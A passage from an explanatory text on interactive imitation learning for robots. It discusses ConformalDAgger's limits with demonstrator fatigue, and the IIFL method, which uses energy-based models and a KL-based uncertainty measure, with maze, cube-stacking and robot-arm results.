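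ConformalDAgger also doesn't distinguish improvements in the demonstrations from declines. If a tired person starts wiping carelessly, the intervals grow, and the robot asks that person for more demonstrations to copy. In the simulation, the system kept only the latest 300 training examples, which helped it forget the old goal. The same limit would discard older answers about rare states even if they were still correct.

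To tell fatigue from a deliberate change, designers can show the person some earlier states again and compare the answers. If someone makes independent mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no questions, their two answers will differ 18% of the time. At 20 questions an hour, repeating a hundred questions would take five hours and produce about 18 differences. Repetition won't reveal a mistake that the person makes every time.

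### Demonstrators who disagree with each other

Two demonstrators can give different answers and both be right, for example when one always passes the pillar on the left and the other on the right. The policy may then average the two routes, and the agent may keep asking for demonstrations, as with a single demonstrator who varies.

Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *IIFL*, address both problems with energy-based models, which give every possible action a score called its energy. Lower energy means a better action, so left and right can both have low energy while straight ahead has high energy. To measure uncertainty, the method trains two such models on different samples of the data and compares the probabilities P and Q that they give to the actions:

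D = KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

If both models give left and right a probability of 50% each, D is zero and the agent doesn't ask. If one model gives left 90% and the other gives left 10%, D is about 5.1 bits.

A simulated maze with a fork and a windy corridor shows why an agent needs both an energy-based model and requested help. Ordinary behavioural cloning got stuck at the fork because it averaged the two routes. An energy-based model trained only on recordings chose a route but couldn't recover when the wind blew it off course. IIFL, which trained an energy-based model on both recordings and requested help, reached the goal in all 100 trials.

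Datta and colleagues then simulated 100 cube-stacking robots supervised by ten programs. The programs were split into four groups, each of which grasped the cube by a different face. IIFL completed 26.7 stacks on average, compared with 7.0 for an earlier method with ordinary networks and none for IIFL with help assigned at random. This supports using uncertainty to decide when to help, but the robots didn't learn from the help in this experiment, so it doesn't show that the chosen answers made better training data.

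The robots did learn in a physical test, where four robot arms pushed cubes around an obstacle with help from two people. When both routes were equally long, one person went clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The table gives averages over three trials:

| Method | Successes | Collisions that required a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 2.0 | 51.0 |
| Energy-based model, recordings only | 20.3 | 35.3 |
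| Ordinary networks, requested help | 7.0 | 47.3 |
| IIFL | 36.3 | 37.0 |

The energy-based model made a larger difference than the requests did, since it did better with recordings alone than ordinary networks did when they could request demonstrations. But it took 18 times as much computing time to train as ordinary networks did, and 82 times as much to choose an action.

IIFL assumes that every supervisor performs the task well or nearly so. If one supervisor always steers into the pillar, the model could learn that as a third acceptable route. Asking that person again would produce the same answer, and a different answer from another supervisor wouldn't show who was wrong. For every disagreement, designers would also have to ask each person whether the other's route is acceptable.
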